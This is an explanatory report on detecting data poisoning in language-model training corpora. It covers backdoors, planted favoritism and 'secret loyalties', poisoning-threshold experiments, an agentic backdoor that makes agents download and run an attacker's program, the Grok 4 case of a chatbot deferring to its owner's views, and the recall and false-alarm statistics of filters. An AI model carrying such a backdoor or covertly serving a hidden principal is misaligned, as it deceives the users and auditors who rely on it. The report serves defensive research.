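# Finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

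## What is being searched for, and by whom

Data poisoning means planting text in a language model's training data so that the model acquires a behavior its developer does not want. In experiments since 2025, a few hundred documents were enough to give models a simple hidden behavior, and the number needed hardly grew with the size of the model or of its training data. Anyone looking for such documents has to search through billions of harmless ones, often without knowing what the planted ones are about.

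### Tokens, documents and the two stages of training

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which can be whole words or fragments of words. A *document* is one unit of source text, such as a web page, a scientific paper or a file of program code. The *pretraining corpus* is the collection of documents that developers first train a model on, by having it predict the next token across trillions of tokens. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, this first stage of training gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power.

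Most of the text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Developers discard most of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the filtering for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Papers, code and a few other sources brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, or about 930 tokens per document. The final training mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, and its web portion came from 3.15 billion documents. Searching the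 final mix therefore means examining about one eightieth as many web documents as searching the raw crawl.

That corpus is modest by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion.

*Fine-tuning* comes later and uses far less data. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, typically a request paired with a good answer, to shape how it responds. For Olmo 3, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2,152,112 examples in the main fine-tuning set. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives about 45 billion tokens for everything after the base model was finished, less than 1% of the pretraining total. The proportions vary between developers, and K2-Horizon's largest model saw some 330 billion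 tokens in fine-tuning. Many developers also now add a middle stage of more carefully selected text. A developer can have a strong model check every one of two million examples, and have people check a fair number, but nobody can check billions of web pages as closely. The developer does not write all the fine-tuning data. Of the Olmo 3 examples, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between members of the public and chatbots.

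### Backdoors, favoritism and secret loyalty

A *poisoned document* is a training document that someone planted to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. The purpose behind a document makes it poisoned, so a planted article admiring a company can read exactly like a sincere one. This is one reason why reading a document is not enough to tell whether it is poisoned.

A *backdoor* is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular *trigger* is in the input, so a backdoored model looks normal in tests without the trigger. The trigger can be a password-like string or a feature of the situation. *AI Integrity*, a policy report (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), gives the hypothetical example of a coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when the input contains signs of American software, such as the comment conventions that US programmers use.

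*Entity favoritism* is a tendency to favor one person, organization, product or state over comparable ones, and it needs no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures it using pairs of competing entities. The researchers take a sentence that praises one entity, swap in the other's name, and check which version the model rates as more likely. Averaging over 20 sentence pairs kept out of training gives a score from 0% (always against the entity the attacker prefers) to 100% (always for it). A high score shows that the model favors the entity, but not why, since a model may rate one car maker above another because most of the web does. To attribute the preference to planted text, a researcher must compare the model with one trained without that text.

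The most serious member of this family is the *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the *principal*, and its examples include an adversary state and an AI company executive. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

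Kwon and colleagues classify such loyalties by breadth of activation and breadth of action. Activation ranges from a trigger the attacker fixed in advance to the model continuously judging for itself whether the situation offers an opening. Action ranges from one action specified beforehand to whatever the model judges will serve the principal. A password that makes a model insert one known security flaw is narrow on both dimensions, and amounts to a backdoor that benefits a particular party. Planted favoritism of the kind just described would be fairly broad in activation, since it can appear whenever the entity or its rivals come up, but narrow in action, since the model only speaks well of the entity. A model that checks every task for chances to help its principal, and chooses its own means, is broad on both.

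Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness and agency for that last case, though they expect it may become possible soon. They worry least about systematic political bias because they think standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. This is plausible for attitudes that evaluators already test, such as sympathy for a ruling party, but standard evaluations are less likely to catch a preference for a mid-sized software vendor that no evaluator thought to test for.

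The principal is a better starting point for a search than the trigger, which can be almost any string or circumstance. A principal has to be an identifiable actor with interests, so a defender can at least list candidates. Kwon and colleagues call this a "tractable defensive foothold" that accidental misalignment does not offer.

### Favoritism that nobody planted

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a chatbot that favored his opinions. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (The Star, 2025) reported that it sometimes looked up Musk's position on an issue before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt, described in *Grok* (2025). He asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts and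 answered "Israel". But in another user's run, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

Willison checked the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede every conversation, and found nothing about consulting Musk. His best guess was that the model had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and reasoned from those facts. On July 15 xAI gave much the same account and treated the behavior as an unintended fault. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what the company or Musk might have said so it could align itself with them. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) also covered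 this change.

Outsiders cannot check this explanation against the training data, and fixing a behavior in the prompt does not prove where it came from. But the explanation fits what Willison saw. If it is correct, even a thorough search of Grok's corpus would have found no planted documents, because the text behind the favoritism would have been ordinary statements about who made Grok and who owns the company. Under the definition that requires intention, the case is not a secret loyalty, even though a user would have had trouble telling the difference.

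### Removal, proof and tracing

"Finding the poisoned documents" can mean any of three tasks, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

*Removal* happens before training, so there is no model whose odd behavior could guide the search. The searcher ordinarily knows neither the principal nor the trigger, and a list of likely principals is a guess that helps only if it includes the right name. The aim is to leave too few poisoned documents in the corpus to have an effect. The searcher must therefore find a large part of them, but need not be certain about any one document, because a developer can accept losing some clean text along with the poison.

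*Proof* is needed after training, when someone has to show that data was planted. The searcher might be a security team that suspects an employee, or a regulator looking into a complaint. The search begins with an allegation, which may reveal the trigger if a user has stumbled on a backdoor, or the principal if the behavior plainly benefits someone or an informant has named someone. In a good case it reveals both. A handful of documents may be enough, but each must stand up to challenge, and the wording of a document rarely shows why somebody wrote it. The searcher therefore needs records of where the data came from and how it entered the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep auditable records of this kind in addition to filtering for poisoned content.

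*Tracing* starts after people have noticed that a model favors some entity. The searcher knows which entity is favored, but not whether that entity is a principal or whether a trigger exists. The source could be planted documents, a large number of sincere ones, a few fine-tuning examples, or, as with Grok 4, a chain of inference with no particular document behind it. The search must therefore allow for the result that nobody planted the favoritism, which a method that always returns a ranked list of suspicious documents does not.

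*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models with secret loyalties and tested five auditing methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, at five levels of help to the auditor. Detection improved once the auditors knew the principal. They were looking for a behavior in a model, though, so the result doesn't show whether the same knowledge helps as much when searching a corpus.

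Only the developer and those it gives access can attempt removal. Outsiders can attempt proof or tracing in the data only if the data is public, and for most models it is not. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 releases with downloadable weights but mostly closed training materials disclosed enough for an outsider to reproduce the training data, while all 14 fully open releases did. An independent researcher can therefore search the corpus of Olmo 3 or of K2-Horizon, which comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data, but must rely on behavior alone for most other models.

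Leaving the search to developers has a weakness, because an insider who can plant documents may also be able to influence the search for them. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists company employees as possible attackers, along with foreign powers and misaligned AI systems. If the principal is an executive of the company, the people running an internal search may report to that executive.

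### Scoring a search, and a reference corpus

Three numbers describe how well a search works. Suppose a collection holds two poisoned documents and eight clean ones, and a search flags one of the poisoned documents and two of the clean ones.

- *Recall* is the fraction of the poisoned documents that the search finds. Here it is 1 of 2, or 50%.
- *Precision* is the fraction of the flagged documents that are in fact poisoned: 1 of 3, or 33%.
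- The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of the clean documents that the search wrongly flags: 2 of 8, or 25%.

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both get worse when the search flags more clean documents. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, so it also depends on how common poison is in the collection. If the same search ran on a thousand clean documents and the same two poisoned ones, with its recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, it would flag 250 clean documents and one poisoned one, and precision would fall from 33% to 0.4%.

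Recall is also hard to measure, because computing it requires knowing how many poisoned documents the corpus contains, and nobody knows that for a real corpus. Researchers can measure recall only where they planted the poison themselves, so how well any recall figure applies to a real attack depends on how closely their planted documents resemble the attacker's.

Real corpora are much larger than these examples, and poison in them may be far rarer. To illustrate the scale, this report uses a *reference corpus* of 15 trillion tokens in 15 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. No developer has reported a corpus with exactly this content, but its size is realistic. It is close to the token count of the largest K2-Horizon model and to the average document length of the Olmo 3 pool. The figure of 250 comes from an experiment in which that many documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor.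 Other behaviors may need more, and the figure is not an estimate of how much poison real corpora contain.

In the reference corpus, one document in 60 million is poisoned. A reviewer who read a million randomly chosen documents would have about a one in sixty chance of finding a poisoned one.

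## How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poison by its share of the training data, which made large models look safe because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share of a bigger corpus. The October 2025 experiments behind the reference corpus's figure of 250 suggested that the number of documents matters instead. If so, poisoned documents get harder to find as a corpus grows, because the same number is mixed in with more clean ones.

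### The older assumption of a fixed share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus, which would be 15 million documents in the reference corpus. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots through *post-training*, which is fine-tuning and whatever else follows pretraining.

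Three of the four planted behaviors were still measurable after safety training. Two of those three were backdoors, one that made the model produce gibberish and one that made it repeat the contents of its prompt. The third had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another, or a false claim to a true one. The fourth behavior, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poisoned share of the pretraining data in tenfold steps for gibberish, the easiest behavior to plant, and found a clear effect down to 0.001%.

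In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-repetition experiments in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.01% of the data for gibberish and 0.1% for prompt repetition, and ran nine unrelated experiments in the same training run to save money. Both backdoors worked, but the model had not been post-trained when they tested it.

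These results don't show whether the poisoned documents' share of the corpus or their number matters. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant about a million poisoned tokens. Separating the two required an experiment that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean text.

### Seventy-two models

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion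 for the largest. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus.

For the two smaller sizes, they also trained on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. That made 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and poison count. They trained each combination three times with different random starting conditions, which gave 72 models.

The planted behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, the team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. They then compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average and is higher for random text than for fluent text. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down and the attack had succeeded.

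Models of every size reliably learned the behavior from 250 poisoned documents, but no model did from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training, and the result with 500 was similar.

The runs with half and double the clean text are the best test, because the model stays the same and only the dilution of the poisoned documents changes. In the 600-million-parameter model, the behavior appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

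Anthropic's account of the study includes charts of how the behavior developed as each model trained on more poisoned documents. The smallest model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 of them, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 125. For the larger models, 100 poisoned documents were probably almost enough, and the minimum could be well below 250, but nobody tested this by training a model with 150.

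### The same 250 documents as a share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each corpus gives the share:

| Training data | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 40 billion tokens (2 billion) | 0.001% | Yes |
| 140 billion tokens (7 billion) | 0.0003% | Yes |
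| 260 billion tokens (13 billion) | 0.00016% | Yes |
| 15 trillion tokens (reference corpus) | 0.0000028% | Not tested |

The last row is an extrapolation. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether 250 documents would still work in a corpus that large. The largest standard corpus in the experiments was 22 times the size of the smallest, and the reference corpus is 58 times the size of the largest.

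Another source of doubt is that Souly and colleagues never used more than 40 tokens per parameter in these runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 15 trillion tokens would suit a 750-billion-parameter model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus would get 1,875 tokens per parameter. Their result is therefore better evidence about very large models trained on very large corpora than about small models trained for a long time.

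### Batches and updates

Gibberish is an unusually crude behavior, so the team also planted one that leaves the model coherent, in which the trigger makes it switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of public models whose developers also released checkpoints saved during training. The team could therefore resume pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from about the halfway point instead of pretraining from scratch each time.

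The researchers varied the poison's share of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, however much clean text was mixed in. The researchers also added purely poisoned data about a quarter of the way through the original training run, halfway through, and just before the end. With the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters) held constant, the model learned the behavior after about four batches in every case, so the amount of clean text it had already trained on made no visible difference.

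Those four batches held about 4,100 poisoned samples, though, which is far more than 250. The behavior was different, but the way training works may also explain part of the gap. A model processes a whole batch of documents, here 1,024, before adjusting its parameters once (a *gradient step*), so a batch full of poison produces only one update.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so packing many poisoned samples into one batch wastes most of them. Their models did need more poisoned samples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, scattering 250 documents through the corpus is close to the most efficient arrangement, because nearly every document gets its own update. Ordinary shuffling of the training data scatters them this way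 without any effort from the attacker.

### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed.

They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through the company's public interface. For the language-switching behavior, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

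An equation that the team fitted to the Llama results shows how weak the dependence on dataset size was. With *n* for the total number of examples and *β* for the number of poisoned ones, it reads:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Solving for *β* shows that if the dataset grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The team warn that many other equations would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used to predict results outside the range they tested.

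The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number changes little with the size of the model and its data. It could still differ for a developer who uses other training settings, and outsiders rarely know what those settings are.

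### Why count may matter more than share

Larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned documents, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues point to both effects. If the two roughly cancel out, the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as models grow.

Dilution by itself also seems to have had little effect, since doubling the clean text for the same model made little difference. One plausible reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so billions of ordinary documents contain nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. This would also explain why the number of poisoned documents might matter less for other kinds of planted behavior.

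*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that dilution can matter. The researchers inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, using from one to 256 copies, and measured how well models memorized them. With the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly all tasks when trained on the larger corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies to memorize material than a 1-billion-parameter model did.

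This doesn't contradict the backdoor experiments, because remembering a passage is different from responding to a trigger. But it does show that a fixed count doesn't apply to everything models learn from rare text. A fixed count may also be a poor guide to entity favoritism, where a planted opinion about a well-known company competes with everything else on the web about that company.

Share clearly matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law:

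Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here Δ is the increase in perplexity, *ε* is the poison share, and *C* and *a* are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The researchers were studying overall damage, so they used larger poison shares than backdoor studies do.

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but they are far too small a share of the corpus to make the model noticeably worse. In Souly and colleagues' tests, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Developers who wait for benchmark scores to fall before searching the corpus will therefore probably miss the attack.

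### How well the effect lasts

A backdoor that exists halfway through training may be gone by the end. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the rate of language switching slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, but they had three cases and drew no conclusion about why. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

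Wei and colleagues saw something similar with memorized text. The final model had forgotten text inserted only in the first quarter of training, but when they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of it than when they spread it over the whole run. A poisoned document near the end of the training order may therefore have a larger effect than one near the beginning. This matters for developers who add a final stage of selected text, because little clean training follows any poison in that stage.

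Users interact with models after post-training, and there is little evidence that 250 poisoned documents are enough to leave a working backdoor at that stage. In what they call simulated alignment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%.

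That result is less reassuring than it looks because the training directly targeted the planted behavior. Developers train against behaviors they already worry about, such as compliance with harmful requests, in a similar way, but they can't do this for a behavior they haven't thought of. The team say they did not test whether the planted behavior survives realistic post-training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a gibberish backdoor survives two stages of post-training on ordinary helpfulness and safety data. It clearly survived when 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, or about a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts. So 250 documents might leave a lasting gibberish backdoor, but nobody has shown it.

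### A harder behavior, after full post-training

The most relevant newer study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted a far more dangerous behavior. Its models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and the backdoor made them issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The models then went through three clean stages of post-training: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. The researchers tested each model on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 attempts per prompt. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. They chose this generous standard because a deployed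 agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once.

In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts at the same three sizes.

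Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, which supports the idea that they learn more from each example. But every model was trained on the same corpus, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus were both fixed, and the result can't show which of the two matters.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison. These are the results after all post-training for the rare-string trigger, with a single training run behind each row:

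| Model | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts on which the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
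| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |

With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, or about 14 out of 1,000. Counting every attempt separately, the malicious command appeared in 0.07% of responses, around 22 out of 32,000. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect looks real, but it is weak.

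The results are also noisy. Twenty times as many documents gave a lower figure, which the researchers attribute to chance in single runs. Even at 0.1% poisoning, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The three rows with 50,000 documents range from 0.6% to 20.8%, which doesn't support a simple rule based on count, but single runs vary too much to refute one.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 0.0% of prompts in all five runs, two using the rare string and three using the ordinary trigger.

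This result may mean that a harder behavior needs more than ten times as many documents, but the documents were also much shorter. At 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, the 2,500 documents total 500,000 tokens, or about 200 each. That total is close to the 420,000 tokens Souly and colleagues used to plant the gibberish behavior, whereas 250 documents of this length total only about 50,000. The two studies also differ in the behavior they planted and in how much post-training followed, so nobody can say which difference made 250 documents too few.

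The number of poisoned documents is still the figure to plan a search around, because a search accepts or rejects whole documents. An attacker who wants a more useful behavior to survive post-training may have to plant thousands of documents, rather than the 250 in the reference corpus, which would leave more for a search to find.

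## How much recall a search needs, and how many false alarms it raises

A search that examines every document in a corpus flags the poisoned documents it catches and also the clean ones it mistakes for poison. Let *N* be the number of documents, *k* the number of poisoned ones, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

documents flagged = *r* × *k* + *f* × (*N* − *k*)

The reference corpus has *N* = 15 billion documents, of which *k* = 250 are poisoned. A filter with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 15 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 67,000 would be poisoned.

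Better recall barely changes this, because the first term can never exceed 250. Precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| 0.1% | 15 million | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.001% | 150,000 | 1 in 670 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 1 in 8 |
| 1.5 in 100 million | 225 | 1 in 2 |

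Half the flagged documents are poisoned when the two terms are equal, which gives the rate in the last row, 225 divided by 15 billion.

The same filter, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, would do well on a small dataset. In a fine-tuning set of 60,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 60 clean ones, for a precision of 79%.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged documents. A developer cleaning a corpus before training can delete all 15 million, which is 0.1% of the text. The Olmo 3 team's ordinary quality rules removed far more, 84.6% of web documents. But the loss may be uneven. A filter that looks for praise of companies could delete a large part of the corpus's product reviews.

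Fifteen million flagged documents are far too many for people to read. At one minute each, they would take one person 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

### Why a second filter helps less than it should

Running a second filter on the documents the first one flags can reduce the false alarms. If the second filter also flags 0.1% of clean documents, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, only 15,000 of the 15 million false alarms remain. Recall falls too, because a poisoned document is caught only if both filters flag it. If each filter has 90% recall, and their misses are also independent, together they would catch 81% of the poisoned documents.

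The two filters' errors are unlikely to be independent. The first filter flags a clean document because something about it is odd. It may be a badly scanned page, a list of serial numbers, a clumsy machine translation or a blog post about data poisoning. If the second filter also looks for odd text, it will flag many of the same documents.

Even a small correlation matters. Let *φ* be the correlation between the two filters' errors on clean documents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. If both have false-alarm rate *f*, the fraction of clean documents that both wrongly flag is:

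*f*² + *φ* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.1% and a correlation of only 0.01, about 165,000 false alarms remain, eleven times as many as with independent errors.

Measured correlations between language models are much higher than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

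By the formula above, a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 5.9 million of the 15 million false alarms. This is only an illustration, because the models got about a third of Kohli's items wrong, and the errors of filters that misjudge one clean document in a thousand may be more or less correlated.

Choosing stronger models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. A second filter that uses a different kind of evidence, such as where a document came from, would probably help more than a second model reading the same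 text.

### Reading documents at random

A searcher without any filter can read a random sample. The chance that *n* randomly chosen documents include at least one poisoned one is:

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives about 3*N*/*k*. For the reference corpus, *n* is 180 million documents. For the fine-tuning set, with 250 poisoned examples among 60,000, *n* is about 720, which one person could read in a few days.

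By the same arithmetic, a clean sample is only weak evidence that the corpus is clean. If a reviewer reads *n* documents and finds no poison, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below 3/*n*. After a million clean documents, the reference corpus could still contain 45,000 poisoned ones. Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned document when reading it, which is doubtful for something like a planted product review.

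The limit of 3/*n* also applies to testing a filter. To confirm a false-alarm rate below 1.5 in 100 million, a developer would have to run the filter on 200 million documents known to be clean and get no false alarms, but nobody can certify that many web pages as clean.

### Removal: how many documents survive

If *s* is the largest number of poisoned documents that can survive removal without having an effect, then:

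recall needed = 1 − *s*/*k*

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents never produced the gibberish backdoor, so 100 is a natural first value for *s*. The table also includes a more cautious value of 50, because their larger models began to show the behavior soon after 100 documents.

| Documents planted | Recall needed if 100 are harmless | Recall needed if only 50 are harmless |
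|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 98% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

An attacker who plants ten times as many documents therefore makes the search much harder. The developer could miss 40% of 250 documents but only 4% of 2,500. The developer also doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted, so it has no single level of recall to aim for.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall" because so little poison is enough for an attack to work. That is true if the attacker plants tens of thousands of documents. If the attacker plants only 250 to create a gibberish backdoor, 60% recall might be enough. Hu and colleagues studied a different backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's program, and nobody knows how many poisoned documents can stay in the corpus before that backdoor works. If 250 could stay, removing 90% of 2,500 planted documents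 would be enough.

The formula also treats recall as an exact fraction, but the number of documents a filter catches varies by chance. At 60% recall, 100 of 250 poisoned documents remain on average, so more than 100 remain almost half the time. To keep the number at 100 or below in 95% of cases, the filter needs a recall of about 65%.

Even that figure assumes the filter catches or misses each document independently. Documents from one attacker often share a style or a purpose, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average recall of 96% across 25 test attacks could mean the filter caught every document in 24 attacks and none in the other, which would succeed.

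Removing most of the manipulated data from an image classifier's training set can leave the damage in place. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images, for example by adding a small white patch and changing the label. Removing 80% of the manipulated images and retraining from scratch didn't remove the effect, since one training image in 500 was still manipulated. Image classifiers differ from language models in many ways, but for both, the outcome depends on the manipulated data that the search misses.

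### Tracing: one find may lead to the rest

Someone tracing a known behavior can begin with much lower recall. The chance of finding at least one of *k* poisoned documents is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*, again assuming the search catches each one independently. With 250 documents, a recall of 1.2% gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The searcher can then look for other documents from the same website or account, or with the same unusual phrase.

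False alarms matter much more in tracing than in removal, because someone has to recognize the one poisoned document among everything the search flags. If the team can read 1,000 documents, the false-alarm rate must be below about 1 in 15 million. A good tracing search is therefore very strict, even though it misses most of the poison at first. A good removal search flags documents more freely and deletes a lot of clean text as a result, so a filter built for one task may need a very different threshold for the other.

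Finding some of the poisoned documents doesn't always help find the rest. Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible to detect the other manipulated samples from the known ones when the known samples are few and the manipulation is subtle. Their argument concerns detectors that learn from the samples themselves. An investigator who also has records of where each document came from can use those records to connect the documents.

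Finding only some of the poisoned data is sometimes enough to repair the model. One method Goel and colleagues tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters most closely tied to the identified data. It removed the white-patch backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the manipulated images. But it also made the classifier noticeably less accurate overall, and it failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes.

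### How lawyers estimate what they missed

All these calculations depend on recall, which a developer can only estimate for a real corpus. Lawyers have a similar problem in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones and then show the court that it has found most of them.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a way to estimate a search's recall with a statistical guarantee. Before the search begins, reviewers label randomly chosen documents until they have a fixed number of relevant ones. They then check how many of these the search finds by itself. If there are 14 and the search finds them all, the reviewers can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 80%, because a search with 80% recall would find all 14 only about 4% of the time.

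This works because relevant documents are fairly common in lawsuits. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers need to label about 1,400 documents to find 14 relevant ones. In the reference corpus, they would need to label about 840 million to find that many.

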